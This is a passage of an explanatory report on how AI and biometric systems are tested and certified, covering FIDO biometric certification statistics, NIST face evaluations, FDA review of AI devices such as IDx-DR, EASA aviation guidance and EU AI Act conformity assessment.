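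The scheme has two programmes. One covers the biometric components of login devices, such as fingerprint sensors. The other, added in 2024, covers services that compare a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. Laboratories in both programmes follow version 4.1 of the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), which the Alliance's *Face Verification Resource Documentation* lists as active.

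### From application to laboratory

In its certification policy, the FIDO Alliance (2024) divides the process into six steps:

1. The vendor applies and signs a contract with an accredited laboratory.
2. The vendor hands over the product, a test harness and the documentation. The laboratory checks that everything is there and normally tries the product out briefly.
3. The laboratory carries out the tests under a plan that FIDO's secretariat has approved.
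4. The laboratory sends its report to the vendor and the secretariat, which approves it, rejects it or asks for clarification.
5. The vendor requests a certificate and pays a fee for each operating point tested.
6. FIDO issues the certificate.

A sensor maker often sells its component to another company, which builds it into a device that the laboratory never sees. The sensor maker therefore writes an Allowed Integration Document, which lists what that company may change, such as the thickness of the glass over the sensor. The document also describes the intended environment and how many attempts a user gets. The laboratory tests samples from across the permitted range. It may assess other details, such as a protective cover over a camera, by reasoning alone if that is enough. The target of evaluation is therefore a family of configurations, and the laboratory measures only some of them.

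The vendor's harness has to let the laboratory enrol people, verify them live, store what the sensor captured, and compare the stored samples offline later. Because the vendor wrote this software, the laboratory checks it by running the stored samples through the offline program in their original order. Every decision must match the one made live.

If the product is software that runs with ordinary cameras, the vendor supplies it as a sealed package that only the laboratory controls. Even a cloud company that hosts the package must not access the software inside, and the vendor must not receive or keep the test images. For other products, FIDO's policy lets the laboratory share biometric data with the vendor under an agreement, but the laboratory cannot reuse shared data to retest a changed product.

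### What each level requires

Login components can earn one of four levels:

| Requirement | Level 1 | Level 1+ | Level 2 | Level 2+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the accuracy test | 25 | 245 | 25 | 245 |
| Limit on false accepts | 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Limit on false rejects | 7% | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| Limit on successful spoofs, for each kind of spoof | 15% | 15% | 7% | 7% |
| Vendor's own figures | Mandatory | Optional | Mandatory | Optional |

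Section 3.4.3.1 of the requirements contradicts this table. It sets the 1% limit on false accepts for Levels 1 and 1+, and the 0.01% limit for Levels 2 and 2+. The FIDO Alliance's 2024 version had the same contradiction, and a 2025 revision meant to fix inconsistencies between levels did not correct it.

The table is almost certainly right. The statistical part of the same document applies the 1% limit to Levels 1 and 2 and the 0.01% limit to the "plus" levels, and a test of 25 people could not support a 0.01% limit. Biometric Update's *Elan gets Level 2 FIDO Biometric Component Certification from Fime* also gives the limits for a Level 2 fingerprint product as 1% for false accepts and 7% for false rejects. The product had no false accepts and 3.6% false rejects.

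To pass, a product must have an upper confidence bound below the limit for each kind of error. FIDO uses a one-sided 80% bound, so a product whose true error rate is exactly at the limit has about a one in five chance of passing. With the 95% bound used earlier, that chance would be about one in twenty. FIDO argues that vendors aim well below the limits to avoid failing by bad luck. That is probably true of most vendors, but it does not protect a buyer from a vendor willing to submit a weaker product in the hope that it passes by luck.

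### Live trials and stored comparisons

The vendor chooses the threshold, and the laboratory keeps it fixed for all the tests. Otherwise the vendor could use a lenient setting when the laboratory counts false rejects and a strict one when it counts false accepts.

To measure false rejects, the laboratory has each person enrol and then try to verify their identity ten times. Conditions such as lighting and expression for faces, or pressure and moisture for fingers, vary between tries. Staff may not coach anyone. The error rates apply to whole transactions, which may include several attempts and should last no more than 30 seconds. If the sensor captures no usable sample in any attempt, the laboratory counts the transaction as a false reject.

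The false reject rate leaves out people who cannot enrol. If someone fails to enrol three times, the laboratory recruits someone else. A sensor that cannot enrol 5 of 30 recruits but always recognises the other 25 therefore has a false reject rate of zero, although one person in six could not use it. The laboratory must report the enrolment failures to FIDO, but none of the four levels sets a limit on them.

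The participants must also have had a chance to get used to the product, so first-time users would probably have more trouble than they do. All participants are at least 18. FIDO sets target shares for age and gender, and groups skin tones similarly.

The laboratory measures false accepts offline by comparing every stored transaction with the enrolment records of all the other people. The resulting false accept rate is for a single transaction by a stranger who makes no effort to deceive the system. If a device allows five transactions before it asks for a PIN, a rate of 0.01% gives such a stranger up to a 0.05% chance of getting in.

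### Why 25 people and why 245

If there are no false accepts, the laboratory uses the rule of three at 80% confidence instead of 95%, which lowers the bound from 3/n to 1.61/n.

Among n people there are n(n − 1)/2 distinct pairs. With 25 people there are 300 pairs, so the 80% confidence bound is 1.61/300, or 0.54%, which is below the 1% limit. With 245 people there are 29,890 pairs and the bound is about 0.0054%, below the 0.01% limit, though 180 people would have been enough to meet it. The figure of 245 fits the stricter 95% rule, which gives a bound of 3/29,890, almost exactly 0.01%.

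For false rejects, the calculation counts each person once. With 25 people and no errors, the bound is 1.61/25, or 6.4%, just under the 7% limit. At 95% confidence, the same result would show only that the false reject rate is below about 11%.

If there are errors, the laboratory bootstraps by person, as described earlier. FIDO simulated a test with 245 people who each made five transactions, which gives 298,900 comparisons. The upper bound on the false accept rate reached 0.01% when there were 23 false accepts, an observed rate of about 1 in 13,000 comparisons.

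The calculation for an error-free test assumes that all the pairs are independent, but pairs that share a person are not. If a matcher tends to confuse Anna with other people, it is more likely to make a mistake on Anna and Ben, on Anna and Carla, and on every other pair that includes her. Each pair shares a person with 2(n − 2) other pairs. If the results of two such pairs have a correlation of ρ, the design effect is:

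design effect = 1 + 2(n − 2)ρ

With 245 people and a correlation of only 0.01, the design effect is 5.86, so the 29,890 pairs are as informative as about 5,100 independent ones. The upper bound on the error rate for an error-free test then rises to roughly 0.03%, three times the limit. With 25 people and the same correlation, the design effect is only 1.46, and the bound is about 0.8%, still below 1%. The larger test supports a stronger claim but depends much more on the assumption of independence.

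A count of comparisons can therefore make a test seem larger than it is. Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance launches comprehensive selfie biometric IDV certification program* reports that certification is based on at least 10,000 test verifications. A laboratory could pass that number with only 33 people by comparing ten transactions from each person with the records of the other 32, which would give 10,560 comparisons.

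Fingerprint tests can involve even fewer people than the table shows. FIDO lets a laboratory count up to four fingers of one person as separate subjects, and 123 people are enough for a test with 245 subjects. The laboratory never compares one finger with another from the same person. But someone with dry or worn skin will probably have trouble with several fingers, so two fingers from one person provide less evidence about false rejects than fingers from two people would.

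### Masks, videos and gelatin fingers

A matcher that almost never mistakes one person for another may still accept a photograph of the right person. FIDO therefore requires a separate spoofing test with 15 people. The laboratory makes 14 kinds of fake for each person and presents each fake ten times, for 2,100 attempts in all.

Six of the 14 kinds must be simple fakes that a layman could make in less than a day. For a face matcher, these include a printed photograph, a photograph shown on a phone, and a deepfake video made from one picture with a cheap tool. The other eight kinds take more skill or better source material. Examples are a paper mask, a video of the person, and a gelatin finger cast from a mould. At least four of these eight must target the product's particular technology. FIDO leaves out the most elaborate attacks, such as silicone masks and 3D-printed faces.

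Rejecting a badly made fake wouldn't show that a product can detect good ones, so the laboratory first checks each fake's quality, for example by confirming that it fools another matcher that has no spoof detection. The product must then resist each kind of fake separately. Out of 150 attempts per kind, it may accept at most 10 at Levels 2 and 2+, and at most 22 at Levels 1 and 1+. Services that compare selfies with identity documents may also accept at most 4% of all the attempts combined.

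These limits apply to the observed rate, not to a confidence bound, so the spoofing test amounts to simple acceptance. If a particular kind of fake truly succeeds 7% of the time and the attempts are independent, the product has about an even chance of staying within the 10 failures permitted for that kind.

A more serious weakness is that the laboratory must give the vendor the recipes, procedures and materials for the fakes "well in advance of testing". A vendor could tune its detector to those fakes. A good result would then be weaker evidence that the detector can catch fakes its developers have never seen, which are what an attacker would try to make. Keeping even a few of the 14 recipes secret until the test would measure this better.

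The spoofing test also leaves out injection attacks, in which an attacker bypasses the camera and feeds an image or video directly into the software. For face verification, version 4.1 requires only that the vendor document its protections and that the laboratory check the documentation. A vendor that wants those protections tested needs a separate evaluation, such as the one by the laboratory Ingenium that Biometric Update's *iProov certified for biometric deepfake protection with Ingenium IAD test* describes.

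### What reaches the buyer

The laboratory's report covers the product's configuration, the participants, the environment, the thresholds, the error rates and their uncertainty. The laboratory also keeps a log of every interaction with the product, which FIDO can ask to see. But it is allowed to send the report only to the vendor and FIDO, so others can read it only if the vendor shares it.

Buyers of face verification services can consult a public register. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Certified Products* gives these results for two Level 1 products:

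| Product | Laboratory | False accept rate | False reject rate | Successful spoofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iProov Dynamic Liveness | Ingenium Biometrics | 0.021% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| Candour-Biometrics 1.4.0 | TÜV Informationstechnik | 0.00% | 4.40% | 1.76% |

The entries also list the software versions and each certificate's expiry date, but they omit the number of people tested, the threshold and the confidence bounds. These omissions make it hard to tell how narrowly a product passed. For example, a false reject rate of 4.4% could mean 11 rejections in 250 transactions by 25 people. If the transactions were independent, the 80% upper confidence bound would be about 5.5%. If the correlation between one person's transactions were 0.5, the bound would be almost 7%, and the product would barely pass.

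Websites can look up a login device in FIDO's metadata service and use the entry to decide what the device's owner may do, such as check an account balance or transfer money. According to the FIDO Alliance, the biometric part of an entry includes the certification level, the certified rate for spoofs, and the self-attested false accept and false reject rates. An entry may therefore show the vendor's own false accept rate of 1 in 10,000 for a device that the laboratory tested only against a limit of 1 in 100.

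### The rate that the vendor attests to

At Levels 1 and 2, the vendor must attest to a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000 or better, with at most 5% false rejects. It must test at least 245 people by FIDO's procedures, or 775 to claim 1 in 100,000. It must also attest that it tested the same system, at the same threshold, that it gave the laboratory. If the vendor is honest and careful, its test gives better evidence than the laboratory's own test of 25 people. But the vendor's attestation is what ISO/IEC calls a declaration, and the vendor has the most to gain from it.

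FIDO's policy treats self-attested results as "checklist items" and does not expect the laboratory to analyse them in depth. The requirements add one numerical check, in which the laboratory compares the vendor's claim with the mean of its own bootstrap results (close to the false accept rate it observed). If that mean is higher than the claim, the claim cannot go into the metadata.

Each of the 25 people makes ten transactions, and the laboratory compares each transaction with the records of 24 others, which makes up to 6,000 comparisons. A single false accept is a rate of 1 in 6,000, which is already worse than 1 in 10,000. To support the claim, the test must therefore have no false accepts at all. The chance of that depends on how much independent information the 6,000 comparisons contain:

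| True false accept rate | Chance of passing if they are worth 300 independent comparisons | Chance of passing if all 6,000 are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, as claimed | 97% | 55% |
| 0.02%, twice as high | 94% | 30% |
| 0.1%, ten times as high | 74% | 0.2% |

If all 6,000 comparisons were independent, the check would catch almost every vendor whose product was ten times worse than claimed, but it would also reject nearly half of the vendors whose claims were exactly right. But ten photographs of Anna will usually give similar results against Ben's record, so the effective number of independent comparisons is probably much closer to 300. It may be even lower, because the same people appear in more than one of the 300 pairs.

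Suppose 1% of people have faces that a matcher consistently confuses with 5% of other faces, and that it makes no other mistakes. About 2% of all pairs include such a person, so the overall false accept rate is 2% × 5%, or 0.1%. A group of 25 people has a 78% chance of including no such person, and even if it includes one, the matcher may not confuse that person with any of the other 24. The matcher therefore has about an 84% chance of passing, even though its false accept rate is ten times the claimed rate. Taking more photographs of the same people would not change this, but testing more people would, since a group of 245 has less than a 9% chance of including nobody with such a face.

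The vendor's figure can also affect how many fingers a person may use. If the device accepts any of B enrolled fingers, the combined false accept rate is:

combined rate = 1 − (1 − single-finger rate)^B

FIDO does not allow the combined false accept rate across all enrolled fingers to exceed 1 in 10,000. A vendor that attests to a rate of 1 in 50,000 per finger can therefore let users enroll five fingers, while one that attests to 1 in 10,000 can allow only one. Because the calculation uses the self-attested rate, a vendor that overstates its accuracy also gets permission for a riskier configuration.

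The requirements do not specify whether a product that must be self-attested loses its certificate if the check fails. iProov's product has a Level 1 certificate under version 4.0, although the laboratory's figure of 0.021% is about twice the rate that Level 1 vendors must attest to. The product easily met the tested limit of 1%, but the register does not give the number of errors, so readers cannot tell whether the excess over the self-attestation rate is more than chance. The metadata service would be more useful if it gave the laboratory's measured rate and upper bound as well as the vendor's figure.

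### NIST measures algorithms and certifies nothing

NIST publishes error rates from its Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, known until 2023 as the Face Recognition Vendor Test, but sets no pass mark and issues no certificate. It runs the developers' software on data it keeps secret, as it does in its newer AI Technology Evaluation. For face recognition, the data are images such as visa photographs and police mugshots.

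NIST can measure much rarer errors than a laboratory with 245 volunteers can, because its image collections are very large. It reports how often an algorithm fails to match two photographs of the same person when the threshold is set to allow, for example, only one false match in a million comparisons.

NIST has also used these collections to compare demographic groups. In a 2019 report on 189 algorithms, it found that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, while differences in missed matches were usually smaller. FIDO's demographic evaluation is optional and requires at least 245 people. It limits false rejects to 6% for each age, gender and skin tone group, but does not compare false accepts. According to Biometric Update's *BixeLab joins FIDO Face Verification program, certifies Aware*, Aware's product is certified as meeting FIDO's standards for fairness.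 Even if the product passed the optional evaluation, the result would not cover differences in false accepts, the kind of error that NIST found varied most between groups.

A NIST result applies to the submitted algorithm, which may differ from the one in the product on sale. A developer can submit a research prototype or a large model that runs too slowly for a door lock, and sell a smaller model. The product also has its own camera, image processing and spoof detection, which this evaluation does not include. Even if the algorithm is the same, NIST sets the threshold using its own images, and the product may come with a different threshold. A buyer who sees a NIST score in an advertisement should ask for the exact version NIST tested, proof that the product contains it, and the error rates at the product's own threshold.

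FIDO's laboratories test the camera, the software and the threshold together on live people, so their results are closer to what a buyer will experience. A certifier could combine the two approaches by measuring rare false accepts on a large sequestered image set and testing the complete product on a smaller group of people. The laboratory would have to confirm that both tests used the same matching software and that the stored images resembled those from the product's camera.

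### IntelliVision's claims

In December 2024 the FTC brought a case against IntelliVision, whose face recognition software is used in home security systems and smart-home panels. IntelliVision had advertised that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and no gender or racial bias. The FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for these claims and had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, not the millions of faces it claimed. The company settled, and the final order of January 2025 requires it to have competent and reliable testing to support any future claims about accuracy, bias or spoof detection.

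Each of these claims would need a different test. NIST's comparison could show whether an algorithm was among the most accurate, but the company would still have to show that its product used that algorithm. For bias, a certifier could show at most that the differences between specified groups were smaller than a stated margin for both kinds of error, because no finite test can establish that there is no bias.

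According to the FTC, IntelliVision also lacked adequate evidence for its claim that photographs and videos could not fool its system. Even rejecting all 2,100 fakes in a FIDO test would not support a claim that strong. If the attempts were independent, that result would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.14% of such fakes succeed, and this bound would apply only to the 14 kinds of fake the laboratory made.

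## What government agencies check in medicine, aviation and the EU

Government agencies that decide whether a medical device, an aircraft part or a high-risk AI system may go on sale usually measure less than a FIDO laboratory does. They mostly examine tests that the maker ran or paid for. In the European Union, national governments authorise independent organisations, called notified bodies, to do some of this work.

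| Regime | What the maker must show | Who measures | Who decides | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Safety and effectiveness, or equivalence to a device already on sale | The maker or its contractors | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | A public summary, often without test details, and sometimes a published trial |
| EU aviation | That the component works safely in its stated operating conditions | The applicant | The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) | The rules, but rarely the evidence for a particular product |
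| EU AI Act, self-assessment | "Appropriate" accuracy, among other requirements | The provider | The provider | Accuracy figures in the instructions for use |
| EU AI Act, notified body | The same | The provider, and the notified body if the provider's tests do not satisfy it | The notified body | The same |

### Routes to the American market

The FDA has three main routes to market for medical devices. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices, and the maker must prove safety and effectiveness with its own evidence. Jones Day's *FDA Permits Marketing of First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Device* (2018) explains that De Novo review is for novel devices with lower risk. This route also requires the maker to prove safety and effectiveness with its own evidence. For 510(k) clearance, the maker only has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already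 on the market, called the predicate.

Nearly all AI devices take the 510(k) route. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 691 devices that reached the market between 1995 and 2023, of which 668 went through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and three through premarket approval. According to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), 510(k) clearance does not require prospective testing on people, in which researchers recruit new patients under a plan written beforehand. A maker can often rely on stored scans instead.

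### The trial of an eye-disease detector

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first medical AI system that could give a result without a clinician reviewing it. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness, and refers patients with more than a mild form to an eye specialist. Because no similar device was on the market, the FDA assessed it through De Novo review.

The evidence came from a trial that Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe. In 2017 they enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no known eye disease at ten US primary care practices. The trial worked as follows:

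1. Before it began, an outside contractor locked the software. The contractor kept the results and images from IDx, the maker, until the data were final.
2. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training and took two photographs of each eye. The system asked for new pictures if the quality was too low.
3. A certified photographer then took wider, three-dimensional photographs and scanned the thickness of the retina.
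4. Three expert readers in Wisconsin graded these better photographs by majority vote, without seeing the system's verdicts.
5. The statisticians made no interim analyses and compared the verdicts with the grades only after the database had closed.

The plan contained two pairs of thresholds. The trial had to statistically rule out the lower pair, called "floors" here, with a 2.5% risk of error for each. The upper pair were targets that IDx had discussed with the FDA.

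| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 75% | 77.5% |
| Target | 85% | 82.5% |
| Patients analysed | 198 with the disease | 621 without it |
| Correct verdicts | 173 | 556 |
| Estimate | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 81.8% to 91.2% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The estimates differ slightly from the raw proportions because they come from a statistical model. For specificity, the model also corrects for how the trial recruited patients.

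The lower confidence bounds for IDx-DR's sensitivity and specificity were both above their floors. The lower bound for specificity, 88.3%, also exceeded the 82.5% target. But the lower bound for sensitivity, 81.8%, was below the 85% target, so the system met that target only on the point estimate. When Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system exceeded its 85% endpoint, they are applying simple acceptance, as defined in an earlier section.

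The choice of threshold matters a great deal in practice. By a standard binomial calculation, finding 161 of the 198 sick patients would have been enough to rule out a sensitivity of 75%. Ruling out 85% would have required finding 179, six more than the system found. A certifier could therefore attest to a sensitivity of at least 81%, but not of at least 85%. If the true sensitivity is 87.2%, a trial would need about 2,000 sick patients, ten times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of showing that it is above 85%.

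### Missing patients and the mix of cases

The analysis left out 81 of the 900 people. Eight did not complete the procedures, and 40 had no completed expert grading. Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated the results as if the system had been wrong about all 40. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, below the target, but its interval of 76.7% to 84.2% was still above the floor.

The system could not read the photographs of the other 33, ten of whom had the disease. Counting those ten as misses gives a sensitivity of 173 out of 208, or 83%. If a clinic instead refers everybody whose photographs the system cannot read, all ten reach a specialist and sensitivity is 88%, but specificity falls from 89.5% to 86.3% on the raw counts. The certificate should state which of these results a buyer can expect.

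The mix of patients also affects the sensitivity. Partway through, the trial began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases, and they supplied 101 of the 198. The statisticians corrected the specificity for this but not the sensitivity. IDx-DR detected every case at the more severe grades of retinopathy, so all 25 misses were milder cases. It would probably miss a larger share in a clinic where more of the cases are mild.

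An almost identical version had earlier achieved 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop of about ten points partly to less experienced photographers and less selected patients. The later study also used a stricter reference standard. In the laboratory study, experts graded the same flat images the system received, so they could miss swelling that only the three-dimensional photographs show. As with the Epic sepsis model, the earlier figure could be accurate and still poorly predict performance in a clinic.

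Few AI devices have public evidence as good as the IDx trial. IDx paid for the trial and is listed among the authors' affiliations, but contractors managed the data and held the software, and the people grading the photographs did not know the system's output. The FDA advised on the endpoints, statistics and design, then reviewed the results. The published paper includes the protocol and statistical plan, so outsiders can check the pass marks, though not the program's code.

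### What later devices have to show

Once the FDA had authorised IDx-DR, later devices of the same type could use it as a predicate, according to BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy*. The FDA found one such device, AEYE-DS, substantially equivalent in November 2022, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database.

A device cleared by this route may still have been tested on patients. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of AEYE-DS with over 1,200 patients. Most of its authors work for the device's maker, and the paper appeared almost four years after clearance.

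For most devices, outsiders can find much less. The 2025 study of 691 devices counted how many had each of these details on record:

| Detail reported | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any details of a study | 368 | 53.3% |
| Number of cases | 323 | 46.7% |
| At least some prospectively collected data | 53 | 7.7% |
| Demographic characteristics | 31 | 4.5% |

The median number of cases, where available, was 300. If a quarter of those cases came from ill patients, a measured sensitivity of 87% would have a margin of error of almost 8 percentage points.

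Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for registered trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorized by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial, and their table lists four of those trials as retrospective. Twelve devices had results in the trial registry, and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial.

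The title's figure of three devices refers to evidence about whether patients lived longer or stayed healthier, which a certificate of performance does not have to establish. The 28 trials that measured accuracy or similar quantities are more relevant to such a certificate. The search relied on links in the FDA's 510(k) summaries, so it would miss trials not linked there. This may partly explain why the 2025 study found a larger share of devices with prospective data.

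The FDA can see material in an application that it does not publish, and Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that the agency also has non-public ways to monitor devices after sale. Missing public evidence therefore does not prove that a review was careless. But a hospital that wants to know how a cleared device performed, and on how many patients, will often have to ask the maker.

### Why aviation's software rules fit learned components badly

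Aviation authorities have long relied on tracing software to its requirements. Engineers start with what the aircraft must do, break this down into requirements for each system and each program, and link every piece of code to a requirement. They then test the software against each requirement and check that the tests have run all the code. If a program contains the rule "if the aircraft is descending too fast, sound the alarm", a reviewer can find the requirement behind it, and a tester can try a descent on either side of the limit.

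This does not work for the runway detector described earlier. Engineers can require it to find the runway, but they can't break that requirement down into one for each of its millions of weights. Checking that tests have exercised all the code is not much help either, because processing a single photograph runs almost every line of a neural network's code. A test on one sunny landing could achieve nearly full coverage without showing whether the detector works in fog.

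EASA (2026) makes the same point in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, warning that passing requirements down through the design may not fully describe a learned component's behaviour. For an image detector, the difficulty is that nobody can derive its answer to a new image from the requirements. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of a working group at a European aviation standards body, instead attributes the difficulty to AI's "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". That seems mistaken for a detector with fixed weights, which can give the same answer every time it is given the same image.

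### EASA's approach and the industry standard

EASA's answer is to add evidence about the data and the training. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements leading down to the code and tests leading back up. EASA uses a W, whose middle part covers the learning process. In outline, the applicant does the following:

1. It defines the component's task and the conditions in which it will operate.
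2. It collects and labels data, and shows that they represent those conditions.
3. It trains the model and verifies that performance carries over to new cases and survives small disturbances in the input.
4. It converts the model for the aircraft's computer and tests it again in that form.
5. It verifies the complete system against the original requirements.

The applicant measures performance as part of this process. EASA suggests that authorities ask how the applicant selected and labelled its data, and whether the tests cover normal, abnormal and borderline conditions. It also suggests that each authority decide which evidence it can review itself and which may need independent assessment, but it does not specify which evidence belongs in each group. The amount of evidence should depend on the risk, so a tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently checks its output.

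EASA's AI rules are not yet final. In November 2025, the agency published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. According to Unmanned Airspace, it covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to build the general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. In June 2026, it published a draft of its third concept paper, which it says adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human intervention. In September, it still described both the November specifications and the concept paper as proposals.

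The companion industry standard, which covers the development and assurance of aircraft systems that contain machine learning, is also unfinished. EUROCAE and SAE International, an American engineering society, are writing it through a joint committee formed in 2019, under the names ED-324 and ARP6983. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the two organisations to the US aviation authority, gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE later listed the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and planned the supporting information and worked examples for June 2027. Until the standard and EASA's specifications are final, an applicant has to agree with EASA on what evidence will be enough.

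### What the AI Act asks about accuracy

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers many industries. Its strictest requirements apply to systems it classifies as high-risk, including those used for certain purposes, such as hiring, and those that serve as safety components in certain products, such as medical devices. *Article 15* of the Act requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and requires the provider to declare that level and the metric in the instructions for use.

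The Act sets no minimum score. An outsider cannot test whether performance is "appropriate" until somebody chooses the metric, the population and the minimum. Accuracy may be the wrong metric, as it was for the program that called every patient healthy, but the article does not name a better one. The duty to declare a figure is still useful because it gives buyers and authorities a definite claim to check.

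Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, who assesses a system depends on its use. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, changed the rules for products and postponed the dates.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | When the requirements apply |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as those for identifying people by face | The provider or a notified body, at the provider's choice, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
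| Other listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components in products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, which may be a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety components in aircraft and machinery | Whoever assesses the product under its own law | Through each sector's own rules |

A public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body for biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use. Makers of some products may assess the products themselves if they follow harmonised standards. If a product contains a high-risk AI component, its maker may do this only if it has also applied standards or official specifications that cover all the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

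The requirements for the listed uses were originally due to apply from August 2026. According to the amending regulation, they were delayed because standards and national preparations were late. Under an exception in the same regulation, a provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the new date can keep selling that type of system without further certification, as long as the design stays the same. Some older systems may therefore never be assessed under the Act.

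### How a notified body can test

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the procedure for a provider that assesses itself. The provider checks its own quality management system, its technical documentation, and whether its development process matches that documentation. No outsider takes part, so the result is a declaration in ISO/IEC's vocabulary.

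A notified body also begins with documents, but it has stronger powers than most auditors. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and may get full access to the training and test data where relevant. It can ask the provider for further evidence or tests. If it is "not satisfied" with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It gets access to the trained model and its parameters only after other reasonable means have failed.

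If the system passes, the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". The assessment covers documentation, so a system can get this certificate without any outsider having run it. Annex VII requires the certificate to identify the system and give the conclusions of the examination and any conditions. It does not require a verified error rate, a number of test cases or a confidence interval.

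### The state of the standards

Harmonised standards are meant to fill in the details that the Act leaves open. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them at the Commission's request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks each standard against the Act before listing it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a listed standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

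The first of these standards, EN 18286, came out in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October as the date it enters into force as a harmonised standard. EN 18286 specifies how a provider should run its quality management system, so following it does not establish how often a product is wrong. The standard described in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was still a draft open for comment in May.

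To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on delayed AI standards that do well in the comment stage. The comments on those standards will have to wait for the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025), so the first editions may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

The standards also determine how much outside checking takes place. If no harmonised standard covers accuracy by December 2027, providers of biometric systems will have to use a notified body. Once suitable standards exist, a provider that applies them in full can assess its own systems. A good standard for measuring accuracy would make the provider's figure more reliable, but outsiders would examine fewer systems.

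### Reviewing the maker's test or repeating it

Of these regimes, only the AI Act's notified-body procedure explicitly requires the assessor to run its own tests, and only when the provider's tests are not good enough. The FDA and EASA mainly review the evidence developers submit.

The best argument for reviewing a maker's test instead of repeating it is that a second test can be expensive and add little. Repeating the IDx-DR trial would have meant recruiting another 900 patients, and the new estimate would have been about as uncertain as the first. Repeating a badly designed test would also repeat its flaws, while an agency that comments on the plan beforehand can improve the reference standard and the pass mark. In the IDx-DR trial, an outside party held the software and the grading was blinded, which removed many of the maker's chances to influence the outcome.

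In aviation, repeating the applicant's tests is often impractical. No agency will refly the roughly 30,000 approaches that would be needed to support the runway detector's claim. Both the applicant and the agency have to rely on simulation, so the agency's time is probably better spent checking the simulator and the training data.

The argument for measuring performance again is that a reviewer sees only what the maker submits. A report may not show abandoned runs, patients who appear in both the training and test data, or a faulty scoring program. But the new test must use new data, or it will repeat any fault in the old data.

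Cost is a much weaker objection for devices that makers test on stored scans. In the 2025 study, 252 of the 305 devices with a known method of data collection had only retrospective data. An agency could test such a device on its own secret collection of scans without recruiting anybody, as NIST does with face recognition algorithms. Building the collections would be expensive, because each must match the intended patients and scanners and have reliable labels. But radiology accounts for 78% of AI devices on the US market, so a few collections for common examinations could probably serve many products.

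An agency could retest a random sample of devices instead of all of them. If it chose one device in ten, a company with ten devices would face a 65% chance of at least one retest and could not know in advance which device would be chosen. The AI Act's rule is a weaker deterrent because a notified body has to find its reason for doubt in documents that the provider wrote.

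## Who may certify: competence, independence, access and payment

A developer that wants a certificate usually chooses and pays the company that tests its system, so a buyer has to judge the assessor as well as the result.

An assessor needs to know both statistics and the field in which the system is used. A radiologist can see that a scan has the wrong label, which a statistician may miss. But the radiologist may not realise that ten scans of one patient are weaker evidence than scans of ten patients, which a statistician will allow for. Few people have both skills, so most assessors will need a team.

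The assessor should also have had no part in building the system. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and then evaluates them, so that reporting a fault means criticising its own work. The example is convincing, although Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, and she gains if buyers insist on formally qualified assessors.

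Even a skilled outside assessor can do little if they don't have enough access to the system or if the developer can suppress a bad result. Assessors also make mistakes, so somebody has to check their work.

### What accreditation tests

Accreditation bodies assess laboratories against the standard ISO/IEC 17025 and product certifiers against ISO/IEC 17065. They read the organisation's procedures, check its staff's training, watch the staff work and return at intervals. The accreditation covers only the tasks it names, so a laboratory accredited for electrical safety cannot cite that accreditation for its tests of a face-matching system.

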